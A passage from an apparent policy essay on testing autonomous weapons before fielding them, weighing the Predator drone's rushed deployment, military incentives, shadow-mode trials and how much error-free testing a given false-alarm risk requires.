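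Both sides of the debate over whether to finish testing before deployment can cite the Predator drone. Weiss writes that it went from concept to deployment in less than 30 months, although it often failed in bad weather and targets were very hard to make out through its cameras. Commanders accepted these faults because they needed the drone quickly and expected upgrades to fix them. But a person flew the Predator and could doubt what its cameras showed. An autonomous weapon with the same cameras would not have that check, so Weiss wanted tests completed before deployment.

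Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Schneider that militaries have strong reasons to test well, because unreliable weapons are useless to them and their soldiers' lives depend on the weapons working. He also thought that large language models, which are particularly hard to test, would not pass the Pentagon's review for use in autonomous weapons. His argument about incentives is persuasive for misses, which endanger the soldiers, but weaker for false alarms, which may harm bystanders who have no say in the weapon's development.

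One compromise is to field the software before allowing it to act. It can run in the background while people do the work as before, and developers can compare its labels with what people later find. If 20 robots each passed 500 new harmless objects a day, they would reach 28,500 within three days. In practice it would take longer, because they would often pass the same objects on the same roads. This approach gives developers realistic data quickly without exposing bystanders to the software's errors, but it does little for soldiers who need a working weapon now.

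The amount of evidence should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a false alarm only sends a robot on a short detour, a rate of 1 in 100 may be acceptable, and testing 300 harmless objects without an error is enough to show it. But if a weapon attacks whatever it flags, every false alarm is an attack on something harmless, even if there is only one for every 9,500 harmless objects it checks.
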